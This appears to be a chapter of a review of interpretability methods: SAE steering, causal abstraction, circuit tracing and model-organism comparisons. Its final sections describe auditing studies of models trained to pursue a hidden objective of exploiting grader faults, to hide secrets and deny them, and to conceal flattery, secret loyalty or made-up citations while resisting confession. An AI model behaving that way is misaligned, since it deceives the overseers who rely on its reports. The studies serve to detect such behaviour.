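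The strength of a statistical association is a poor predictor of what steering will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared the estimated coefficients of SAE features with the effects of nudging those features. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large, and in four sets of tests they had the wrong sign for 21 to 50 per cent of task-feature pairs. An attribution score predicted the direction of the effect much better, with the right sign for at least 379 of 380 pairs even when the nudges were much larger.

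### Swapping one step of an algorithm

An investigator often wants to know more than whether a part of the network matters, such as whether the network follows a certain algorithm with certain intermediate results. Causal abstraction is a theory of what would make this true. It requires an algorithm with named variables and a mapping from each variable to its own part of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

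The standard test is the interchange intervention. We run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. Then we run the base again, but replace one part of the activations with its value from the source run. We make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the answers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

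Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that must compute whether two inputs, p and q, are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

score = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

The score is 0.08 when both inputs are true and negative otherwise, so the network is always right. The obvious algorithm stores p, stores q and checks that both are true. Suppose we guess that the first neuron stores p. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If we copy p from the source into the base, the algorithm has two true values and answers "true". The same swap in the network sets the first neuron to its source value, 0.60, and leaves the second at its base value, 0.94. The score is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false", and our guess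 fails.

The algorithm isn't to blame. The network has merely rotated p and q by 20°, so each is spread over both neurons. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, looks for the right directions instead of assuming that they coincide with neurons. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching on a different set of axes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, who use variables located this way to predict a model's errors, write the swap as:

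r = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace supposed to hold the variable. QᵀQ keeps the part of a vector that lies in this subspace. I leaves a vector unchanged, so I − QᵀQ keeps the part outside it. The new activations r therefore combine the source's value of the variable with the rest of the base.

In the example, Q has one row, (0.94, 0.34). The base activations (−0.34, 0.94) have a component of 0 along it, which is the base's value of p. The source activations (0.60, 1.28) have a component of 1. The swap gives

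r = (−0.34, 0.94) + 1 × (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28)

The score is now 0.08 and the network answers "true", as the algorithm predicts.

DAS finds Q by gradient descent. It makes many swaps, measures the probability the network assigns to the answer the algorithm predicts, and adjusts Q to raise that probability. The network's weights stay fixed.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge, for four items, whether w = x has the same truth value as y = z. DAS found subspaces for w = x and y = z with an IIA of 100 per cent. They also reached 100 per cent with a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" in one and "mammal" in the other. The subspace that seemed to hold the relation between the two words consisted of two smaller parts, each storing the identity of one word. The equality network's subspaces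 didn't break down like this. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show whether the network has computed the relation at that point or only stored the information needed to compute it.

### Is the price in range?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and tells the model to say yes only if the amount is in the range. A natural algorithm has two yes-or-no variables:

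- L: is the amount above the lower bound?
- U: is the amount below the upper bound?

The answer is "yes" if both are true. Take these two prompts:

| | Range | Amount | L | U | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.00 to 8.00 | 9.50 | yes | no | no |
| Source | 2.00 to 6.00 | 1.00 | no | yes | no |

If we copy U from the source into the base, the base has L = yes and U = yes, so under the algorithm the answer should change to "yes". If we copy L instead, both variables are "no" and the answer should stay "no". The first prediction is a fairly strict test because both prompts produce "no" when the model runs normally. Copying a subspace that held only the final answer would replace one "no" with another and leave the output unchanged.

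Wu and colleagues compared this algorithm with three others that would also solve the task perfectly. They used a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions each variable needs, searched seven of the model's layters, and reported the best of three training runs. The last column gives the results with random directions in place of the learned ones.

| Proposed algorithm | Best IIA | Random directions |
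|---|---|---|
| Stores L only, and checks the upper bound at the end | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Stores L and U | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Compares the distance from the middle of the range with half its width | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Stores the whole range as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca gets 85 per cent of these questions right, so the top two scores are about as high as one could expect. The algorithms in those rows are compatible. The version with one variable is a weaker claim about the network, so it is easier to satisfy.

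A rotation of Alpaca's activations has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so it might fit coincidences in the training prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore learned the directions for L with the range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49, then tested them on 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. With L and U together, the IIA fell only to 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the question, or when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The directions also worked fairly well (IIA 0.71) on questions that Alpaca gets wrong, which suggests that it often follows the same procedure on these questions and narrowly misses the right answer.

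This is about as strong as the evidence for an internal explanation gets in a general-purpose model. The explanation predicts the effects of interventions, including on new kinds of prompt, and can be stated in one line. But the researchers had to think of the algorithm before they could test for it. The task also has few sensible solutions, unlike writing a legal opinion.

### Tracing a circuit

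Anthropic's circuit tracing starts without an algorithm. It builds a diagram of the features that contributed to one answer, and the researchers then read a mechanism off the diagram. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method:

1. Train a replacement for the model's MLPs. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the MLPs *do* to the residual stream. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to it at all later ones.
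2. Run the model on a single prompt and record where the replacement goes wrong. Add these errors back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and hold the model's attention patterns fixed.
3. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node directly adds to another.
4. Remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little, and group features with similar meanings.
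5. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The size of an arrow is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. If a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it adds 2. Fixing the attention patterns makes these contributions add up exactly, but the graph then can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

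Without the error nodes, the replacement is a rough copy of the original model. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of test cases, excluding very easy ones. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match perfectly, but only because they add back whatever the replacement missed. The match is therefore no evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism, and that evidence has to come from step 5.

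Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A graph of the interactions between features showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", as well as a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is evidence that the model had not simply memorized a link from Dallas to Austin.

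### How Claude adds 36 and 59

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5 and carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues found that, inside the model, one group of features instead estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit exactly.

The two results together determine the answer, though neither is enough alone. Suppose the rough estimate places the sum between 88 and 97. Only one of the ten numbers in that range, 95, ends in 5.

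The last digit comes from a feature that responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped to predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped it for a feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the new feature's label because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

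This procedure would be hard to discover from outputs. Both methods give 95, and even their mistakes can look the same. A model that failed to carry the one would answer 85, and so would a model whose rough estimate was ten too low. As with loan networks B and C, the difference matters for repairing the model but not for predicting its answers.

Such clear results are the minority, and the published cases are the successful ones. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts they saw only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

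The checks have weaknesses too. Lindsey and colleagues hold the earlier layers fixed while they change a feature, so some effects inside the model match the graph automatically. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. To change the output, they often had to push features far beyond their normal activation, which suggests that the graph contains only part of the mechanism.

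Some predictions also failed. In one case, features for unfamiliar names seemed to cause refusals to answer questions about people, so activating them should have produced a refusal when the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. Activating them apparently wasn't enough to do so.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

A patch can have exactly the predicted effect and still mislead. Makelov and colleagues show how with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

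h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third neuron alone determines the output. The first holds x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The source is 4 higher than the base in the first neuron and equal to it in the second. The patch splits this difference equally between the two neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

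This is the output we would get by patching the third neuron, although the third neuron hasn't changed. The patch took information from a neuron with no effect and used it to activate a neuron that is normally inactive. DAS looks for any direction that produces the right output, so it could easily find this one.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", where the answer should be "Anna". Earlier research had found that the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the repeated name's position, one in that MLP and one in the residual stream, which was known to carry this information.

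| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names. The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent fall in the preference reduces this to about 6 to 1. Strangely, patching one direction in a layer has this large an effect, while patching the entire layer does nothing useful. Most of the effect also disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed, even though that part can't carry anything to the output. The direction in the residual stream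 easily passes the same check.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard the effects it describes as simply facts about distributed representations. They argue that a direction that flips 4.2 per cent of answers does not capture any relevant structure, and contrast this with an IIA of about 85 per cent in Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had argued in defence of their measure that several parts of a model often share a job, so one part can matter even if changing it alone does not flip the answer.

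In their reply, Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the toy network. The third neuron's direction is obviously correct, but it too has a disconnected part. They calculate that without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the correct direction. This calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. If we restore its length, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the patch gives 5 again, but so does the misleading direction after the same treatment. The check can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy network because it has only one output. The check has more information to use in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

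The two groups disagree more about how to describe what happens in the network than about what happens. Patching the MLP direction changes GPT-2's preference, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 normally sends the position of the name through that MLP. The result of patching the whole layer is good evidence that it doesn't. A successful patch shows that a subspace *can* control a behaviour. To test whether it normally does, an investigator should also patch the whole component that contains the subspace.

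The same problem affects attempts to edit facts. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the weights. This would explain why such edits can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the network stores a fact, which matters for the dispute over whether networks store single beliefs.

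### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that the researchers could list and test every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

There are several ways to compute XOR. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accepts either. Their intermediate steps differ, so they seem to be rival accounts of what happens inside a network that computes XOR.

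Méloux and colleagues found that more than one algorithm could reach an IIA of 1 in the same network, and that one algorithm could reach it at several places. They also worked in the other order, first looking for a part of the network that reproduces the whole behaviour and then interpreting it. Many parts reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single part could have several consistent interpretations.

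Unlike loan networks B and C, which were two networks with the same behaviour, this is a single network with several explanations, and examining its internal values hasn't settled which is right. This matters little to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since explanations with a perfect IIA all predict the tested swaps correctly. It matters more to someone who wants to know which steps the network "really" takes. XOR in a handful of neurons is an extreme case, and with a richer task there would be more ways to tell the candidate explanations apart. But a richer network also has more places to look for explanations, and nobody can list them all to see how many pass.

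The mapping between algorithm and network can cause a worse problem. DAS allows only rotations, but causal abstraction has no such restriction, and some concepts may not lie in a flat subspace. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network fits any algorithm perfectly.

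Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from its activations and compute any variable in the algorithm. After the swap, it translates the result back into activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The mapping itself carries out the algorithm, much as an over-flexible probe can learn parts of speech by itself.

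Sutter and colleagues also did this in practice. On the task with the two names, their mappings reached an IIA of 100 per cent in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. So an IIA can't be interpreted without knowing how complex the mapping was allowed to be. They also found that trained models needed simpler mappings than untrained ones, which suggests that simplicity is informative. But they see no principled way to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

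Rotations are much safer, though not entirely safe. Wu and colleagues also tried their method on a model with Alpaca's design but random weights. Depending on the word, the IIA ranged from 0 to 69 per cent; always giving the most common answer would score 66 per cent. They also found directions that made the random model output "dog" and "give" in place of "yes" and "no". But on new prompts, the random model's score fell to 0, while Alpaca's hardly changed. A fair test of whether a network uses an algorithm therefore needs a simple mapping, a comparison with a random network and swaps between inputs that weren't used to find the mapping.

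### Does a well-labelled feature steer well?

If features are the units in which a network works, turning one up should produce more of what its label describes. To steer with an SAE feature, researchers add its direction v to the activations x:

x_steered = x + α m v

Here m is a typical scale for the feature, such as its highest activation, and α is the strength they choose.

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well changing internal values steers a model's output. A language model rates each steered text 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F). A text that is full of the concept (2) but only half follows the instruction (1) and reads awkwardly (1) gets 1.2. Any zero makes the overall score zero, so a text full of the concept still gets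 zero if it ignores the instruction.

According to the summary in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), SAE features were unreliable for steering and often did worse than simpler methods. One of the methods that did better was asking for the concept in the prompt, a black-box method that doesn't use the model's internals.

The dictionaries may have been poor, and features with better labels might steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on three models. They scored each SAE's labels by how well a language model could use them to predict which texts activate a feature, and scored its steering by AxBench's method. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, which means that if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the one with better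 labels also steers better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Wang and colleagues then picked the features that most changed how confident the model was about its next word. This improved steering by 52.5 per cent over the best earlier selection method. Among these features, good labels were no longer linked to good steering. The comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that a given feature's label is useless. But a label based on inputs may not describe a feature's effect on the output, as happened with the "John" neuron in Llama.

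Hoang and colleagues removed one active feature at a time from Gemma-2-2B, in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next words changed. If a feature acts like a fixed push towards some words, removing it should always change the scores in the same direction.

Among features that help the model recall which country a city is in, 10,632 were active often enough to analyse, and only 25 of these had a single consistent direction of effect. Another 14 to 36 per cent, depending on the type of sparse autoencoder, had effects confined to a few dimensions. Many of the rest fitted none of the categories, so the results don't prove that their effects were random.

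Features for copying a word from the prompt or applying a rule just given in it were even less consistent. Of the 239 that Hoang and colleagues selected across four tasks and three types of SAE, only 3 had a single direction. Yet the features mattered. In one task, the model had to learn from examples which label goes with which words. Removing nine of the features together cut its accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent on questions it had previously got right. Removing nine others that were about equally active left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

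A copying feature does the same job in every context, but its effect on the output should change with the prompt. It has to help produce "apple" when the prompt calls for "apple" and "car" when it calls for "car". Such a feature can be a good part of an explanation, even though a fixed push along its direction won't control what the model copies.

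## Direct comparisons on models whose hidden rule is known

Patching and steering can show what a feature does, but not whether an investigator who knows about the feature can explain the model better than someone who has only read its outputs. Comparing the two requires knowing the right explanation in advance, and nobody knows it for most of what a language model does. Researchers therefore choose a rule, train a model to follow it, and test which methods can recover the rule. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

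### Models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a decision tree. A decision tree is a chain of questions such as "Is the car used?" and "Is the price above 30,000?", where each answer determines the next question. Every input had ten fields, which described a car to buy, a film to watch or a request that might violate a safety policy. Each tree used between one and four of these fields.

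A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each answer, for example "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to give false reasons, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. The rest learned to answer without giving reasons.

The investigator was a language model, GPT-5.1. It saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the trained model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool applied to those ten inputs. It wrote down the rule it inferred, and another language model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the percentage of new inputs on which the inferred rule gave the same answer as the trained model. One tool was the trained model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting its reply with its answer and the word "because" and letting it continue for ten tokens.

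| Added to the ten examples | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Each average has a margin of error of about two points. When the model's own explanations were true, the investigator did at least as well with them as with any white-box tool. When they were false, the investigator did slightly worse than with no tool, because it tended to put fields from the false tree into its rule. Relevance patching and gradient attribution, which calculate how much each part of the input matters, were useful in all three conditions. SAEs and circuit tracing, which look for concepts inside the network, gave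 no reliable benefit in any of them.

Even with true explanations, nearly a fifth of the answers were wrong. Each explanation covers only the branch of the tree that one input followed, and the cut-off at ten word fragments probably hurt accuracy on the longer rules.

The size of the white-box advantage depends partly on what infers the rule. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that used only the ten examples. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with the examples and combined the predictions of the rest by vote. On the models with false explanations it scored 78.5, level with relevance patching. The program relied on the fact that the rule was a tree, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know. But its score shows that the ten examples contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted, so some of the benefit of the white-box tools may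 have come from making up for weak inference.

The tools were much better at identifying the right fields than at recovering the whole rule. On trees with four questions on every path, relevance patching raised the investigator's score for naming the right fields from 34 to 57 out of 100, but raised the accuracy of its predictions only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. Such a tree has 15 branching points, and those that concern numbers also have a cut-off, so an investigator can know that price matters without knowing whether the cut-off is 20,000 or 40,000.

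### What the successful tools measure

Gradient attribution starts from the difference between the model's scores for its two possible answers, Δ = score(yes) − score(no). The model turns each word fragment t of the input into a vector eₜ, and the method calculates how strongly Δ responds to a slight movement of that vector:

importance of a field = Σ ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖, summed over the field's word fragments

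In loan network A, the slope is 1 for income and 0 for postcode, and in network B it is the reverse. The slopes for a single applicant are enough to tell the two networks apart, even if the networks agree on that applicant.

Slopes can mislead at points where a function is flat. SiLU, the function in Qwen3's neurons, has its lowest point at about −1.28, where its value is −0.28 and its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient passes nothing back through a neuron at that point, although the neuron may well affect the output. Relevance patching, which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the slope with the ratio of the function's output to its input, which is 0.22 here. It has similar rules for other components, such as splitting the credit equally between two numbers that the network multiplies.

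One model's hidden rule was to buy the car if it was used. Relevance patching gave the investigator average scores over ten cars: 7.85 for condition, 6.82 for price, 4.80 for year and 0.91 for colour. Condition, the field the rule depended on, scored highest, but only slightly above price.

These scores come from inside the network, but they describe fields of the input, which anybody can see, rather than anything inside it. The ordinary gradient depends only on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it, so it would be identical for loan networks B and C. Someone who could feed a network slightly altered vectors and read its exact output scores could estimate the gradient without seeing the weights.

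Gradient attribution is therefore close to a very efficient version of the basic black-box experiment, in which the investigator changes one thing at a time. The black-box investigator in this test couldn't run that experiment because it had only ten random inputs. An investigator free to choose its own inputs could take one car and vary its condition, then its price, and so on through the ten fields. Zhong and colleagues mention this kind of querying as a natural next step.

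To find out why the other tools failed, they examined what explained the variation in the scores each tool gave to the fields. A score might be high because of the field itself (some tools might always give "brand" a high score), because of the field's value, or because the model's rule uses the field. Only the last helps the investigator. The table gives the share of the variation that each factor explained for the car models, using the five fields that have only two possible values. The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one and lists the words it would predict.

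| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient attribution | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The labels of the most distinctive SAE features mentioned the car's condition about 123 times per input when the rule used condition, and about 110 times when it didn't. They never mentioned colour. The labels were correct that the text described a car's condition, but every input does. The unused postcode neuron in loan network A is a smaller example of the same problem.

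The test put the SAEs somewhat at a disadvantage. They were trained on the original Gemma, before it learned any of these rules, so they may have had no feature for a given rule. Zhong and colleagues tried to keep the models closer to the original by mixing general text into the training, but this didn't help the SAEs much. They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. The agent tried 78 versions and discarded more than 45 ideas, including several based on SAE features. Its final version beat relevance patching by one or two points, mostly by using the same kind of information better.

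### How much any tool could add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can contribute. Let D be the labelled examples, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Then for the best possible investigator

gain in accuracy from adding W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. The unit is the nat, and the outcome of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats.

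The proof starts with an ideal investigator who thinks the chance of "yes" is 70 per cent, and so guesses "yes" and is right 70 per cent of the time. If the tool moves that estimate to 90 per cent, accuracy rises by 20 points, so the average gain in accuracy can't be larger than the average movement of the estimate. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the size of that movement to at most the square root of half the information gained.

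If the model's explanation gives its rule truthfully and completely, Y is already certain and W adds no information, so the limit is zero however good the tool is. A comparison on models that readily reveal their rule therefore can't measure the value of internal tools.

Giving an auditor more examples has the same effect as giving a better explanation. Suppose an auditor knows that a bank uses loan network A or B, with equal probability, and draws applicants from the changed city, where the two networks disagree on one applicant in five. A white-box tool would reveal which network the bank uses. Without the tool, the auditor has to guess until the networks disagree on an applicant, but after that the auditor knows which one it is.

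| Applicants seen | Chance that the auditor is still unsure | Gain from the tool | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 points | 26 points |
| 3 | 51% | 5.1 points | 19 points |
| 10 | 11% | 1.1 points | 8.6 points |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |

The same thing happened with the trained models, but more slowly because their rules were harder to guess. When explanations were missing or false, relevance patching beat the examples alone by about 10 points with three examples and about 4 points with ten.

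An auditor can usually ask a model far more than ten questions, but white-box tools can still matter if the rival rules rarely disagree. If networks A and B disagreed about only one applicant in 10,000, an auditor who tested 10,000 random applicants would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disagreement. The tool would raise average accuracy by at most 0.005 percentage points, so it would appear useless on a benchmark like this one, even if the rare disagreement was what the auditor most needed to know about.

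### Predicting a model's mistakes

Huang and colleagues report a much larger advantage for internals. They tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were correct, including on kinds of prompt they had not used when setting up the method. The output-based method used the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the words of its own answer.

The researchers' best internal method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is still solving the task with its usual algorithm. In one task, the model sees two names and has to pick the one that isn't repeated. The researchers use Distributed Alignment Search on ordinary prompts to find the directions that encode the position of the repeated name. They then run the model on a new prompt, perhaps one with Chinese names, and copy its values along those directions into several ordinary runs. If the answers in those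 runs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has computed the position correctly, and its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The table gives the score for the best version tried of each method.

| Task | Usual prompts: confidence | Usual prompts: simulation | Change to the prompt | Changed: confidence | Changed: simulation |
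|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that isn't repeated | 0.935 | 0.999 | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Is a price in range? | 0.804 | 0.907 | different currency | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Which country is a city in? | 0.836 | 0.924 | both worked examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.810 | 0.785 | an extra, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.919 | reworded question | 0.739 | 0.772 |

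Confidence worked best where the answer has a fixed form. It scored highest on the usual exam questions and reached 0.91 on the city questions when their template was in another language. Its scores also varied widely within a task. One version scored 0.93 on the Harry Potter task with longer passages, but 0.49, no better than chance, when the question was reworded.

The internal method's advantage grew as the prompts moved further from the familiar ones. Huang and colleagues varied the country that the worked examples came from. With Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely fell, and both methods scored 0.93. With Suriname, accuracy fell from 90 to 72 per cent. The score of the output-based method, confidence, dropped to 0.74, while that of the internal method, simulation, stayed at 0.93.

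This result fits the decision-tree experiment better than it first seems to, even though most internal tools added nothing there, because the useful tools in both cases measured what affects the output. When Huang and colleagues trained probes on parts of the activations outside the variable that mattered, some did quite well on the usual prompts, but the probes scored only 0.54 with Chinese names and 0.56 with a different currency. They failed for much the same reason as the SAE features about a car's condition that kept appearing.

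The remaining difference is what the investigators knew beforehand. Huang and colleagues only had to check whether the model was still following an algorithm that earlier research had found in it, whereas GPT-5.1 had to discover an unknown rule. The internal method had little or no advantage on the exam questions, where researchers know how the model picks an option but not how it knows any law or algebra.

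Confidence is also a fairly weak example of an output-based method. Simulation runs the model once for every ordinary prompt that receives a transplant. A black-box investigator could use the same amount of computing to ask the question in many wordings and check whether the answers agree, but the study didn't include a method of that kind. Still, the study provides the clearest example here of a named internal variable, such as "position of the repeated name", doing better than an output measure at a practical task.

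### Finding a hidden objective

In both of these comparisons the investigator knew what kind of thing to look for, but an auditor of a new model often doesn't. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a game to study this problem. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from the automated graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' faults. Then they asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

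*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The tools that worked included SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, which contained documents about the graders' faults. The result suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the model's internals and how much from the data.

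Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared tools more directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret and to deny knowing it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another obeyed an encoded instruction, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man). A separate language model then had to guess the secret.

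When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best method was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A related method, introduced by Marks and colleagues, has the model write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. These two methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the coded instruction and the user's gender. SAEs and the logit lens also improved on the bare conversation, but by less. None of the methods did well on the secret word, though prefilling improved when the auditor asked for the word in another language.

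The internal tools were at a disadvantage here because they read the activations from a conversation in which the model refused to answer, and a model can refuse to reveal a secret without representing it internally. The black-box methods used a better prompt to get a new reply. When the model was using its secret, for instance while giving hints, the internal tools raised the auditor's success in most cases. It would make sense to combine the two approaches by reading the activations during a prefilled reply.

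Black-box methods also differ in how much access they need. Prefilling requires an interface that lets the user write part of the model's reply, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

The training data also affected the results. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models on little besides the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the white-box tools look unrealistically good on the secret word. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation.

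### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and made-up citations. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, followed by one of two kinds of training against confessing. The tougher kind also penalized confessions explicitly. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

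| Tools given to the investigator | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper for making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper for prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

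White-box tools helped on only one type of model. When the model had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. With the tougher training, they made the investigator slightly worse. Honesty steering hurt the investigator's results throughout, because steered models often gave false confessions that misled the investigator.

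Black-box tools clearly did best, taking the top of the table, but without the helper the same methods were no better than plain chat (fifth row). The helper is another language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and runs them all. The SAEs, the logit lens and the activation oracle worked from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which might never bring up the hidden behaviour. (The activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.) So the comparison is partly between a wide search and a narrow one. A white-box tool with its own helper could do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that further work on the tools would probably improve the results.

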